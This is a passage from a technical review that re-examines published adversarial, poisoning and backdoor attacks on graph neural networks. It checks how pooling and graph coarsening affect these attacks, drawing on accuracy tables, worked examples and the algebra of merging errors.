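| Mutagenicity | 74.02 / 48.96 | 76.32 / 66.35 / 43.34 | 81.61 / 73.33 / 61.84 |
| ER_MD | 76.09 / 68.89 | 70.56 / 60.00 / 47.80 | 78.26 / 62.22 / 50.00 |
| DHFR | 71.43 / 63.64 | 72.73 / 68.09 / 63.64 | 75.32 / 68.09 / 63.64 |
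| AIDS | 97.50 / 70.50 | 95.50 / 93.00 / 89.00 | 98.50 / 92.50 / 78.50 |
| BZR | 82.50 / 75.00 | 87.50 / 85.00 / 85.00 | 90.00 / 87.50 / 82.50 |

The attack reduced accuracy on the surrogate by between 7 and 27 percentage points. The paper's text gives larger numbers because it reports relative falls. For D&D, accuracy fell from 76.84% to 49.57%, a drop of 27.27 points, which the text reports as a 35.49% reduction.

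After the attack, the surrogate and both targets were less accurate on D&D than a model that always predicts the larger class. Such a model would be right about 59% of the time, since 692 of the 1,178 proteins belong to that class by Chen and colleagues' count.

The small data sets support much weaker conclusions. BZR has 405 graphs, so a test set of one tenth has about 40, and the surrogate's drop in accuracy from 82.5% to 75% means three fewer graphs classified correctly. The attack changed SAGPool's BZR result by only one graph, as did the random edits. The paper gives one figure per model and data set, with no measure of how much it varies between runs or data splits.

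In the DHFR row, the clean and attacked accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of graphs out of 77 (63.64% is 49 of 77), but the random baseline's 68.09% corresponds to 32 of 47, and 47 is about a tenth of the 467 graphs the paper lists for DHFR. Unless these figures are averages over several runs, the attack and its baseline used different test graphs. All three models score 63.64% after the attack, which may mean that each had begun to predict the same class for every graph.

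### Does the transfer point to the pooling layer?

Averaged over the six data sets, the attack lowered accuracy by 16 points for SAGPool and 18 for HGP-SL, while random edits lowered it by 7 and 9 points. Random edits would therefore have caused close to half of the damage, and the choice of edits accounts for the remaining 9 points or so on each model. This remainder is largest for SAGPool on Mutagenicity, where random edits lowered accuracy from 76.32% to 66.35% and the attack lowered it to 43.34%.

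A stronger random baseline would probably narrow the gap further. Ennadir and colleagues ran random, genetic and gradient-based attacks on SAGPool and TopKPool. Their random attack tries several random edits on each graph and uses the most harmful one. Their attacker has to query the target model to do this, which Tang and colleagues' attacker does not, but the comparison would show how much knowing the pooling scores helps.

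The attack's transfer to SAGPool is easy to explain because the surrogate copies SAGPool's scoring rule. HGP-SL instead favours nodes that differ from their neighbours, so an edit that lowers a node's surrogate score need not lower its rank in HGP-SL. Yet HGP-SL lost slightly more accuracy on average than SAGPool.

Tang and colleagues explain this by saying that the attack finds the few nodes that support the graph's hierarchical structure, so any hierarchical model will extract a different structure from the edited graph. That is possible, but their experiments don't test it. The edits may have harmed HGP-SL through its convolutions, which every edge change disturbs before the first ranking. They didn't test the same edited graphs on a flat model, which would have shown how much of the damage occurs without a pooling layer. They also don't report what share of the nodes the targets kept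 were the wrong ones, although the attack was designed to change that share. A direct check would be to run the target on the edited graph while forcing it to keep the nodes it had kept on the clean one. If accuracy recovered, that would show the damage came from node selection.

On ER_MD, the attack lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 7 points, SAGPool's by 23 and HGP-SL's by 28, even though an attack usually works best on the model it was designed for. The test set has about 45 graphs, so these drops amount to roughly 3, 10 and 13 fewer correctly classified graphs. Chance may account for some of the difference, or the deeper target networks may be more sensitive than the surrogate. Either way, the surrogate's drop in accuracy is a poor guide to the target's.

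### Larger budgets and feature edits

Tang and colleagues also increased the share of each graph's edges that the attack changed, from zero to 25%. On both targets, accuracy fell quickly until about 5% of the edges had changed and then hardly moved. On D&D and ER_MD the attack could not reach 25%, because editing every kept node once changed less than 25% of the edges.

They conclude that a small number of nodes hold the key information about the graph's hierarchical structure, and that edits to the remaining nodes have little effect. This fits the order of the loop, which edits the highest-ranked nodes first. But a loss that doesn't use labels would give a similar curve. Once the edits have scrambled the ranking so much that the predictions have little to do with the true classes, a two-class model will be right about half the time, and more scrambling will not make it consistently wrong.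 Accuracy on D&D, Mutagenicity and ER_MD ended at or near 50% on at least one target. This doesn't explain the results on AIDS and BZR, where attacked accuracy stayed well above 50%, so the later edits there must have been ineffective for some other reason.

The test with feature edits covers only AIDS and BZR. Edge edits raised the error rate more than feature edits on both targets, and combining the two did the most harm. Tang and colleagues attribute the larger effect of edge edits to edges being either present or absent, so that each edit makes a large change.

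But the limits also differ greatly in size. The feature limit allows a total change of 0.05, a third of what it took to displace node 3 in the six-node example, while an edge edit changes an entry of A by a full unit. Edge edits did more harm in the experiment under these particular limits, but feature changes might do more if their limit were larger.

### Later tests of the attack

Chen and colleagues reran the method, which they called PoolAttack, on SAGPool with ten data sets and edits amounting to 30% of the edges. The success rate, the share of attacked graphs on which the attack worked, averaged 24% across the data sets. It ranged from 2.6% on REDDIT-BINARY, a set of social-network graphs, to 58.4% on FIRSTMM_DB, which contains only 41 graphs.

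The rate on D&D was 24.0%, while in the original experiments SAGPool lost 27% of its correct answers after edits to about 2% of the edges. The two figures are close, though they measure slightly different things. A larger budget seems not to have made the attack more effective, which is consistent with the early flattening that Tang and colleagues observed.

The same tests included the fast gradient attack (FGA), which edits edges according to the gradient of the target model's own loss. FGA succeeded on 51% of the graphs on average and beat PoolAttack on all ten data sets. The gap was widest on NCI1, where FGA succeeded on 80.4% of graphs and PoolAttack on 21.6%. FGA used the trained SAGPool network, while PoolAttack worked through its surrogate, so these results do not show that pooling scores are a poor target. An attacker with access to SAGPool could compute the real pooling scores instead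 of imitating them, but Chen and colleagues did not test that version.

Their results also suggest that attacks don't routinely transfer as well as they did in the original paper. Edits they designed with FGA on SAGPool, HGP-SL or DiffPool had only a weak effect on other models. Edits that lower a simple two-step score may transfer better than edits fitted to one trained network, though no experiment has compared the two under the same conditions.

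*Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) presents a more general attack, CAMA. CAMA also begins by ranking nodes, but by how much each contributes to the predicted class rather than by its pooling score. To measure this, it multiplies each node's final vector by the classifier's weights for each class and sets negative results to zero. It then edits the features of the top-ranked nodes or the edges among them. With access to the target, it can try several such rankings in turn until one changes the prediction.

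One of CAMA's targets was a Graph U-Net with four gPool layers, which keep 90%, 70%, 60% and 50% of their nodes. On NCI1, changing a tenth of the features of a tenth of the nodes, each by 0.1, cut its accuracy from 72.2% to 2.6%. An attack that follows the classification loss and checks the outcome can therefore push a two-class model's accuracy far below chance. Editing 10% of the edges cut accuracy to 48.5% with CAMA's most effective variant. On PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, edge edits did more damage, lowering accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 2.3 for feature edits. Whether a pooling network is more vulnerable to edge or feature edits evidently depends on the data and the attack budget, so Tang and colleagues' ranking of the two does not hold in general.

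CAMA's edits also transferred to the Graph U-Net when they were designed on a surrogate with no pooling layers, made of five graph convolutions and a sum readout. On NCI1, the feature edits lowered the Graph U-Net's performance by 24 points, and the most effective edge edits lowered it by about 10. Edits can therefore transfer to a pooling network even when they are designed without pooling scores, which weakens the case that the transfer to HGP-SL came from a shared weakness in the ranking step.

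Wang and colleagues criticise the 2020 attack for overlooking models that apply a readout directly to node vectors, and argue that it loses its effectiveness when the attacker does not know which kind of model they are targeting. They list it among their baselines but report no result for it, so their experiments do not show whether CAMA or the attack on pooling scores does more harm to a hierarchical network.

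## What happens to an injected error when nodes are merged instead of dropped?

In cluster pooling, every node contributes to the smaller graph, so there is no cutoff for an attacker to push a node across. An injected error also cannot disappear with a dropped node, as one did when the attacker joined nodes 4 and 6 in the six-node example. Merging may dilute the error with clean values or pass it on in full. It can also create a new error by grouping the wrong nodes.

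### The merging formulas

DiffPool computes the smaller graph with the usual pair of matrix products:

X′ = SᵀX and A′ = SᵀAS

Here X holds the node vectors to be merged. DiffPool uses one graph network to produce X and another to produce the assignment matrix S, and both networks take the edges and features as input.

An assignment is hard if each row of S has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each node belongs to exactly one supernode. It is soft if a node can divide its total of 1 among several supernodes. DiffPool's assignments are soft, but Ying and colleagues push them towards hard ones by adding to the training objective a penalty that grows as a node's shares become more even.

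With a hard assignment, SᵀX gives each supernode the sum of its members' vectors. Other methods average the vectors instead. *Structure-Aware Hierarchical Graph Pooling using Information Bottleneck* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) introduced HIBPool, which finds hard groups with a standard community-detection algorithm. It then computes the sum, mean, maximum and minimum of each group's vectors and combines the four with a small neural network.

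If the groups stay fixed, the second product determines what happens to an injected edge. With hard assignments, an edge between nodes in different supernodes adds 1 to the weight of the link between those supernodes, and an edge inside one supernode adds 2 to its loop. Soft assignments spread the same weight over every pair of supernodes in which the two endpoints have shares. The entries of A′ always have the same sum as those of A, so DiffPool never loses the edge's weight, though the weight may no longer be recognisable as an edge.

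### Three parts of the feature error

Suppose an attack changes the node vectors from X to X + ΔX and the assignment matrix from S to S + ΔS. Multiplying out gives the change in the supernodes' vectors:

(S + ΔS)ᵀ(X + ΔX) − SᵀX = SᵀΔX + ΔSᵀX + ΔSᵀΔX

The error after merging has three terms, which are derived here rather than taken from a published measurement. The first is the error from changed vectors in the original groups, and the second is the error from the original vectors in changed groups. The third is the product of the two changes, so it is nonzero only if both the vectors and the groups change.

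The second term remains even if the attacker changes no features, because S depends on the edges. When a merging algorithm works on raw features, an edge edit leaves ΔX at zero, so ΔSᵀX is the whole error. In DiffPool, an edge edit normally produces all three terms because the network that computes the node vectors also uses the edges.

Suppose a graph has four nodes a, b, c and d with features 1, 1, 0 and 0, and edges a–b and c–d. A pooling layer sums these features into three supernodes, with a and b in the first, nothing in the second, and c and d in the third, so the supernodes' features are 2, 0 and 0. Ying and colleagues observed that DiffPool leaves some supernodes almost unused. If an attacker adds edge b–c and the layer responds by moving b and c into the second supernode, the supernodes' features become 1, 1 and 0, although every node still has its original feature.

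The first supernode lost what the second gained. Under a summing rule, any regrouping leaves the total across supernodes unchanged, because each row of S adds up to 1 before and after the attack, so each row of ΔS adds up to 0. The second term would therefore not change the output of a sum readout placed directly after the merge. The damage appears only when a later layer processes the supernodes separately, for example with a graph convolution and a rectifier. Under averaging, the changes do not cancel in this way. In the four-node example, the averages go from 1 and 0 in two supernodes to 1, 0.5 and 0 in three, and their total rises from 1 to 1.5.

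#### How easily the groups change

Soft assignments avoid the jump that selection pooling makes at a tie. With two supernodes, a node's share in the first is s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t is the difference between the assignment network's two outputs for that node. The share changes with t at a rate of s(1 − s), which is 0.25 for an evenly divided node and about 0.01 for a node that is 99% in one supernode. The penalty that favours hard assignments should therefore make most nodes insensitive to small edits. But an edit large enough to change t to −t would move nearly all of a firmly assigned node to the other supernode.

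DiffPool's training also makes the b–c merger plausible. Ying and colleagues add a second objective that rewards the assignment network for grouping linked nodes, so an injected edge will tend to pull its endpoints into the same supernode. An attacker may not need the edge, because two distant nodes with the same features and the same surroundings get the same assignment. Ying and colleagues saw DiffPool merge distant atoms in some molecules for this reason. An attacker who can inject nodes could exploit this by copying a target node's features and neighbourhood elsewhere in the graph.

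Edge edits change learned groupings in practice. In *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks*, Manatova, Moriano and Camp (2026) tried to hide a chosen community from DMoN, which computes soft assignments much as DiffPool does. Their baseline attack deletes edges inside the community and adds edges from it to outside nodes, without changing any features. On synthetic networks of 1,000 nodes, larger edit budgets consistently scattered the community over more clusters and mixed it with more outside nodes. Deleting internal edges generally worked better than adding external ones. Communities with distinctive features were harder to hide, probably because DMoN feeds the raw features back in at every layer.

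Replacing the features of rewired nodes with the average of a neighbouring community hid the target even better than edge edits alone. The relative gain was largest where few edges crossed the community's boundary, which is where edge edits alone had been least effective.

These measurements cover a learned grouping method, but not graph classification. DMoN trains on the graph it clusters, without labels, so the attack changes its weights as well as its input, whereas an evasion attack on DiffPool would leave the weights fixed. Manatova and colleagues also ran DiffPool and MinCutPool as clustering methods and got less stable results, because both often put nearly all nodes into one or a few large clusters.

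### When averaging helps

The first term, SᵀΔX, depends on how the attacker distributes the change in the node vectors. Suppose a layer merges 16 nodes into four groups of four, and a second layer merges the four supernodes into one. Ying and colleagues also kept a quarter as many nodes at each step in their two-layer networks. The groups stay fixed, and each node has a clean value of 1.

| Value or error on the 16 nodes | After averaging twice | After summing twice |
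|---|---|---|
| Clean value of 1 on every node | 1 | 16 |
| Independent noise of size σ on every node | σ/4 | 4σ |
| Change of δ on one node | δ/16 | δ |
| The same change of δ on every node | δ | 16δ |

Averaging shrinks independent noise because positive and negative errors partly cancel. Averaging four values halves the noise, and averaging four of those averages halves it again. A change to one of the 16 original nodes also shrinks, because the 15 clean values dilute it. But if all 16 nodes shift by the same amount, the final average shifts by that amount too, because there are no opposing errors or clean values to reduce it.

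Summing 16 nodes instead of averaging them makes the absolute error 16 times as large, but the clean value grows by the same factor, so the relative error is unchanged. Relative error matters more in DiffPool because Ying and colleagues rescale the node vectors to a standard length at each layer. If some clean values are positive and others negative, their total can be close to zero, and even a small error can then outweigh it, whether the layer sums or averages.

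An attacker gains by spreading a change across nodes if the budget limits the change's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A change of length ε to a single node moves the final average by ε/16. Spreading it evenly puts ε/4 on each of the 16 nodes and moves the average by ε/4. Random noise of the same length typically moves the average by only ε/16, so a test with such noise would understate the worst case by a factor of four. For n nodes in equal groups, the factor is √n. Spreading brings no advantage under a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, like the one Tang and colleagues used for features.

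Merging nodes by averaging may not shrink an injected error any further if message passing has already spread it across the group. Suppose the four nodes of a group are joined to each other and to no other nodes, and a layer first replaces each node's value with the mean over the node and its neighbours. A change of δ to one node becomes a change of δ/4 to all four. Averaging the group then leaves the change at δ/4.

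Unequal groups create a further weakness. Suppose the attacker changes one node by δ and also edits edges so that this node gets a supernode to itself, while the other 15 form three groups of five. After two rounds of plain averaging, the change contributes δ/4, instead of the δ/16 it would have contributed in the old grouping. The extra 3δ/16 is the product term, ΔSᵀΔX, with the averaging weights in place of S. It is three times as large as the first term, so we cannot assume that a product of two changes is negligible.

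### Errors that look like signal

Loukas (2018), in *Graph reduction with spectral and cut guarantees*, describes exactly what averaging keeps. Let P be the matrix that averages each group, and P⁺ the matrix that copies each supernode's value back to all its members. Their product, Π = P⁺P, replaces every node's value with its group's average. Π is a projection, so applying it a second time changes nothing.

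In Loukas's toy example, the first three of five nodes merge and the other two stay as they are. An error of 0.3 on all three merged nodes passes through Π unchanged. An error of 0.3 on the first, −0.3 on the second and 0 on the third disappears because its average is zero. An error of 0.3 on the first node alone splits into 0.1 on each of the three nodes, which survives, and 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, which vanishes. Any error splits this way into a part that is constant within each group, which coarsening keeps exactly, and a part that averages to zero within each group, which coarsening erases.

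The same rule applies to the clean features, so coarsening cannot separate them from the error. If an attacker shifts every node in a group by the same amount, the smaller graph keeps that shift just as it keeps a real difference between groups. Summing over hard groups also erases exactly the errors that add up to zero within each group. With soft assignments, an error vanishes if its sum, weighted by the nodes' shares, is zero for every supernode.

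Loukas also asks which groups an algorithm should choose. No smaller graph can preserve every possible vector of node values, so he requires accuracy only for a chosen set R of vectors:

‖x − Πx‖_L ≤ ε‖x‖_L for every x in R

The size ‖x‖_L is the square root of the sum, over all edges, of the edge's weight times the squared difference between x's values at its endpoints, so it is small when x changes little from one node to the next. A common choice for R is the span of the k smoothest independent vectors on the graph, because these describe its large-scale structure. Loukas's experiments used four graphs, including a road network and a protein network. In almost all of them, the best coarsening method removed at least 70% of the nodes while keeping ε below 1.

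Loukas does not discuss attacks, but his guarantee can also cover injected errors. An error that varies slowly over the graph can belong to R, and a good coarsening algorithm will then preserve it. The guarantee is also relative to the graph the algorithm received. After an edge attack, that is the attacked graph, whose smoothest vectors may differ from those of the clean graph, so coarsening it accurately does not undo the attack.

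### How a merge hides a bad edge

With the injected edge, the four-node example is the path a–b–c–d with features 1, 1, 0 and 0. Applied before merging, a filter that removes any edge whose endpoint features differ by more than 0.75 catches b–c, where the difference is 1, and keeps a–b and c–d, where it is 0. Removing b–c restores the clean graph.

Now suppose a merging rule joins b and c first and averages their features. The supernode has a feature of 0.5, and the smaller graph is a chain with features 1, 0.5 and 0. Both remaining edges have a difference of 0.5, so the filter removes neither. DiffPool's formula records the bad edge as a loop on the supernode, while methods that discard loops don't record it. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would make matters worse, because the filter would remove both remaining edges, which come from the genuine edges a–b and c–d, and leave b and c merged.

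A summing rule causes a different error. The supernode's feature is then 1 + 0 = 1, which matches a and differs from d by 1, so the filter removes the link to d, which deletes the genuine edge c–d. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction*, Wu, Chow and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the damage they measured on coarsened citation graphs to supernodes that inherit the effects of poisoned edges in this way.

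Whether b and c merge depends on the rule. Heavy-edge matching, a common coarsening method, scores each edge by dividing its weight by the larger of its two endpoints' total weights, then merges the pair with the highest score. On the path, all three edges score 1/2, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. If the attacker can give b–c a weight of 2, that edge scores 2/3 and each genuine edge scores 1/3, so the rule merges b and c.

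Loukas's own method, local variation, does better here. It merges sets of nodes across which the vectors in R vary least. A hand calculation with his cost formula, using the two smoothest vectors on the path, gives merging b with c about 2.7 times the cost of merging a with b. The method therefore groups the nodes into {a, b} and {c, d}, and the filter can still remove the injected edge between them. Injecting a second edge, a–d, removes this protection because it turns the graph into a ring. All four edges then occupy equivalent positions, so no rule based on structure alone can distinguish the injected pair from the genuine one.

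### Later levels inherit the groups

If b and c are in the same supernode after the first merge, no later merge can separate them. Let S₁ and S₂ be the assignment matrices of two successive layers. The product S₁S₂ gives each original node's shares in the final supernodes. Because b and c have identical rows in S₁, they also have identical rows in S₁S₂, whatever S₂ contains. In the path example, if the next layer merges the b–c supernode with a and takes a plain average, the new supernode has a feature of 0.75. Node c, whose own feature is 0, is now part of a group whose feature is much closer to those of a and b.

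Soft assignments leave limited room for correction. If b and c have different shares after the first layer, later layers can preserve some or all of that difference but cannot increase it, because each row of S₂ contains non-negative shares that add up to 1. The difference is measured here as the sum of absolute differences between the rows for b and c.

The graph convolutions between merges spread the error's effects further. The b–c supernode passes its value of 0.5 to both a and d, and the next assignment network computes its groups from the updated values. An error in S₁ can cause an error in S₂ that the attacker did not plan. A convolution can also weaken the injected error, but it has no access to the separate values of b and c.

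Loukas observed a related effect on clean graphs. Most multi-level methods are designed to make each new graph resemble the previous one, and in his experiments this could cause sudden rises in error, such as one on the Minnesota road network as the reduction approached 50%. He concluded that "decisions early in the scheme can have a large impact later on". His bound on the total error compounds the error from each level, so three levels with an error of 0.1 each can produce a total of 1.1³ − 1, or about 0.33. Local variation limits this build-up by measuring each level against the first graph instead of the previous one, but in an attack the first graph already contains the attacker's edges.

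## Does coarsening amplify attacks or dampen them in experiments?

Two groups with three researchers in common tested attacks on coarsened graphs in 2024 and reached opposite conclusions. Wu and colleagues concluded that coarsening amplifies poisoning attacks. Zhu, Mandulak and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Graph Reduction Against GNN Backdoor*, concluded that it weakens backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a hidden pattern, called a trigger, in the training data so that the model later gives a chosen label wherever the pattern appears. Both groups coarsened graphs as preprocessing for node classification, and neither tested a pooling layer.

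### The poisoning experiment

Wu and colleagues used Cora and two larger graphs, the citation network Pubmed (19,717 nodes) and the co-authorship network CS (18,333 nodes). Their attacker may change 5% of the edges but does not know what kind of model the defender will train, so it designs the changes on a surrogate model. Six of the seven attacks they ran add edges almost exclusively. The seventh, DICE, follows a fixed rule and removes about as many edges as it adds.

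The defender then shrinks the attacked graph and trains a model on the result. Each of six coarsening methods, including heavy-edge matching and three versions of Loukas's local variation, cuts the graph to 32.5% of its nodes. Each supernode gets the average features of its members and their most common label. For comparison, four edge-removal methods keep every node but only 32.5% of the edges. The trained model then classifies the nodes of the full graph, with the attacker's edges still in place, so the supernodes are used only in training.

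The most striking result came from Mettack, which picks edges by estimating how each one would alter the trained model. On Pubmed, it lowered a graph-convolution network's accuracy from 86.15% to 78.07%. After coarsening, accuracy averaged 61.65% across the six coarsening methods and was 45.27% with heavy-edge matching, on a task with only three classes. The best edge-removal method, which keeps each node's links to its best-connected neighbours, raised accuracy to 86.27%. A second table in the same paper has lower figures for three of the coarsening methods, which would reduce the mean to 59.5%.

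The next table shows accuracy on the attacked graph before coarsening, then the average accuracy over the six coarsening methods, calculated from the published results.

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 82.0 → 80.1 | 85.2 → 82.8 | 91.8 → 90.0 |
| NEA | 82.5 → 80.1 | 85.5 → 83.3 | 91.9 → 90.0 |
| PGD | 78.2 → 77.3 | 81.3 → 79.4 | 88.7 → 87.3 |
| PRBCD | 81.1 → 79.7 | 83.4 → 81.2 | 89.0 → 87.3 |
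| STRG-Heuristic | 79.1 → 76.5 | 84.7 → 78.8 | 91.8 → 87.5 |
| GraD | 76.3 → 79.2 | 77.7 → 74.7 | out of memory |
| Mettack | 74.5 → 77.8 | 78.1 → 61.7 | 82.3 → 84.5 |

Average accuracy fell in 17 of the 20 cases, but in 13 of those it fell by less than 3 points. Mettack produced the most alarming result, but on the other two graphs, Cora and CS, all six coarsening methods raised accuracy under that attack, to between 75.17% and 80.00% on Cora and between 83.57% and 85.25% on CS. Edge removal still helped more on CS, bringing accuracy under Mettack back above 90%.

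### How much of the loss comes from coarsening itself?

Coarsening amplifies an attack only if it lowers accuracy more on an attacked graph than on a clean one. Wu and colleagues coarsened clean graphs to compare labels and features, but they did not report the clean-graph accuracy of models trained on those coarsened graphs. Their tables therefore don't separate the accuracy lost to the attack from the accuracy normally lost by training on a third of the nodes.

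Zhu and colleagues provide a baseline for Pubmed by applying the same six coarsening methods to the clean graph and keeping 30% of the nodes. Accuracy, averaged over three kinds of network, was between 82.8% and 84.3%, compared with 84.9% without coarsening, a mean drop of 1.4 points. DICE and NEA lowered accuracy on the full Pubmed graph by less than 1 point, and coarsening then lowered it by a further 2.4 and 2.2 points. PGD and PRBCD lowered it by 5 and 3 points, and coarsening by a further 1.9 and 2.1. Coarsening reduced accuracy by about the same amount whether or not the attack had worked, so the results for these four attacks show no sign of amplification. The Mettack results do show signs of it. Heavy-edge matching scored 83.1% on clean Pubmed, so a general weakness of that method cannot explain its fall to 45.27%.

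CS has no published clean baseline, but Wu and colleagues' separate test of an attack called AGIA offers a rough substitute, because AGIA barely lowered the ordinary model's accuracy on CS, from 92.43% to 92.11%. Models trained on coarsened clean versions of CS averaged 90.9% under the same attack, which suggests that coarsening itself lowers accuracy by about 1.2 points. The losses under DICE, NEA, PGD and PRBCD are only slightly larger, at 1.4 to 1.9 points. The loss under STRG-Heuristic is 4.3 points on CS and 5.9 on Pubmed, so coarsening probably amplified that attack.

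The two experiments can't be compared this way on Cora. Zhu and colleagues' clean coarsened versions scored between 69.0% and 75.6%, lower than most of the attacked versions in the other experiment, so the two set-ups must differ in ways that affect results on a small graph.

Coarsening an unattacked graph can also lower accuracy by as much as the Mettack result on Pubmed. In *Scalable Topology-Preserving Graph Coarsening*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a graph-convolution network on Citeseer, another citation network, and measured 71.6% accuracy on the full graph. With a fifth of the nodes left, accuracy was 54.9% with one version of local variation and 70.0% with another. In the 2024 finding, accuracy on attacked CS graphs dropped sharply as the share of nodes kept fell from 32.5% to 10%. Without the same measurements on unattacked CS graphs, that drop could be largely due to severe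 coarsening.

### What went wrong on Pubmed

Wu and colleagues explain the damage by what happens to the edges the attacker adds. Their merge ratio is the share of these edges that coarsening removes or absorbs into supernodes. For Mettack, it was more than 80% on Pubmed but only 27.82% on CS; for PGD on CS, it was 35.69%. They argue that bad merges do harm, and that edges that survive coarsening also keep acting as ordinary bad edges. But the ratio alone doesn't predict the outcome. Coarsening also absorbed a large share of Mettack's edges on Cora, where accuracy went up.

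A second measure, label mismatch, fits the results better. It is the share of nodes whose label differs from their supernode's. When coarsening kept 30% of the nodes, Mettack raised the mismatch from 42.53% to 53.02% on Pubmed, but only from 40.72% to 42.37% on Cora and from 45.21% to 49.47% on CS. The one large increase coincides with the one very large loss of accuracy. Smaller increases show no such connection. On CS, NEA raised the mismatch by 4.0 points and Mettack by 4.3, yet coarsening lowered accuracy under NEA and raised it under Mettack. Clean graphs already had a mismatch above 40%, so a model can evidently learn well from supernodes whose labels are wrong for many of their members.

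Accuracy under Mettack on Pubmed fell to 64.19% with SCAN, an edge-removal method that keeps edges between nodes with similar neighbourhoods. That is close to the average for coarsening, but SCAN merges no nodes, so merging cannot be the only way to lose this much accuracy.

The defended models help separate the two failures. *GNNGuard* (2020) introduced a defense against training-time edge attacks that reduces the influence of suspicious edges during message passing. On Pubmed, a GNNGuard model scored 84.67% both on the clean graph and after Mettack. It still scored 84.65% when SCAN thinned the attacked graph, while the undefended network lost 14 points. After coarsening, its score fell to between 60.69% and 63.64% with five of the methods, and to 48.01% with heavy-edge matching. The paper's text describes that last change as a 20% decrease, but the figures differ by 36.66 points.

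SCAN keeps the attacker's remaining edges separate, so GNNGuard can weaken them during training, which it can't do once they have been merged. This comparison is the best experimental support for the idea that merging hides injected errors. GNNGuard could still filter the full graph at prediction time, so its failure after merging must come mainly from the weights learned on the supernodes.

The failure was much smaller on other graphs. Under PGD on Pubmed, coarsening lowered the GNNGuard model's accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points. Wu and colleagues describe the model's losses on CS as marginal, although under Mettack its accuracy fell from 92.25% to 87.08% with one coarsening method. They attribute the difference between the graphs to the lower merge ratio on CS.

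### Attacks on a model that is already trained

When Wu and colleagues trained on the clean Pubmed graph and predicted on the attacked one, Mettack did no damage (accuracy was 86.67%), while PGD still lowered accuracy to 81.40%. Mettack therefore works almost entirely by corrupting the weights, and training on a smaller graph changes how those weights are learned. PGD also works at prediction time, when the model's input is the full attacked graph, which may be why neither coarsening nor edge removal changed its effect much.

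Wu and colleagues then tested two evasion attacks, InfMax (which edits node features) and AGIA (which injects nodes), on models trained on reduced clean graphs. They concluded that these models were about as vulnerable as ones trained on the full graph. Across the six combinations of attack and graph, the average change in accuracy from coarsening ranged from −1.8 to +4.7 points, with three gains and three losses. The largest gain was on Pubmed under InfMax, from 62.30% to 67.0%. Coarsening thus did not make the weights more fragile, but attackers in this experiment could not influence how nodes were merged.

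### The backdoor experiment

Zhu and colleagues used Cora, Pubmed, the computer-science citation network DBLP and the much larger OGB-arxiv. Their attacker chooses 5% of the nodes, attaches a trigger of three connected nodes to each, and changes the labels of the chosen nodes to a target class. The defender coarsens this graph and trains a model on it. At test time the attacker attaches triggers to new nodes, and the success rate is the share of those nodes that the model puts in the target class. Each result averages 15 runs, five for each of three architectures.

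The backdoor experiments used the same six coarsening methods as the poisoning study, with one version of local variation as the default. The strongest attack tested was UGBA, which makes the trigger nodes' features similar to those of the node they attach to, so defences that cut edges between dissimilar nodes miss them. When clean accuracy fell by no more than about 2 points, coarsening lowered UGBA's success rate by 10 to 40 points. The table also shows the share of triggers that coarsening merged into fewer than three supernodes.

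| Nodes kept | Pubmed: success / triggers merged | OGB-arxiv: success / triggers merged |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.1% / 0% | 73.4% / 0% |
| 90% | 74.0% / 71.3% | 63.5% / 25.7% |
| 70% | 66.4% / 84.1% | 50.0% / 2.5% |
| 50% | 57.3% / 85.9% | 45.8% / 34.2% |
| 30% | 56.8% / 86.6% | 28.4% / 86.3% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to the merging of triggers. On Pubmed, the success rate fell as more triggers were merged, as expected, although more than half of the attacks still succeeded after coarsening had merged 87% of the triggers. The OGB-arxiv results fit this explanation less well. When the graph was reduced to 70% of its nodes instead of 90%, the success rate fell by more than 13 points, but the share of merged triggers also dropped, to almost nothing. Restored labels may partly explain the lower success rate, because the share of poisoned nodes that got their original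 label back rose from 2.5% to 15.8% over the same range.

The success rate of GTA, an older attack, also fell on Pubmed, from 85.96% to 44.43% with 30% of the nodes left. The size of GTA's decline on the other three graphs is uncertain, because two tables in the paper give different success rates for the unreduced graphs, such as 67.25% and 84.55% on Cora. Success rates for the two versions of a third attack, SBA, which uses random triggers, changed little on Pubmed. Coarsening merged none of their triggers there, but their success rates also had little room to fall, since they started at only 25% and 32%.

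The benefit depended heavily on the architecture. With 70% of Pubmed's nodes left, UGBA's success rate fell from 86% to 81% on a graph-convolution network. It fell from 82% to 68% on GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and from 81% to 49% on GraphSAGE, which can sample neighbours. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the surviving triggers influence these two models less, but did not test this. Architecture does not explain the conflict with the poisoning study, though, because GAT and GraphSAGE also lost between 19 and 36 points when Wu and colleagues coarsened Pubmed after Mettack.

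Edge removal also had different effects in the two experiments. It was the better choice against Mettack, but on Pubmed, randomly removing edges until 30% were left raised GTA's success rate from 85.96% to 97.65%. Removing edges leaves the false labels and trigger features intact and gives each node fewer genuine neighbours to outweigh a trigger.

### Why a trigger can break while a bad edge still does harm

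A backdoor works only if the pattern at test time resembles the one the model learned in training. Suppose a node with feature 0 has a trigger of three nodes with feature 1, attached by a single edge, and no other neighbours. Without coarsening, a layer that averages each node with its neighbours gives the poisoned node a value of 0.5 both in training and at test time. If coarsening first merges and averages all four nodes, the model trains on a supernode with a value of 0.75. The value on the full graph at test time is still 0.5, so what the model learned about the trigger may not apply.

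Mettack doesn't need such a match. If one of its edges causes two nodes from different classes to merge, the supernode has blended features and a label that is wrong for one of them. Any such supernode can distort the model's weights. The studies also measure different outcomes. Wu and colleagues counted correct predictions over all test nodes, while a backdoor's success rate covers only nodes with a trigger. Coarsening could therefore dampen a backdoor while amplifying damage to overall accuracy.

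For example, Zhu and colleagues report a test on OGB-arxiv in which UGBA poisoned 10% of the nodes with triggers of nine nodes each.

| Measure on OGB-arxiv | All nodes kept | 70% of nodes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after clean training | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Accuracy after poisoned training | 56.4% | 37.2% |
| Backdoor success rate | 70% | 50% |

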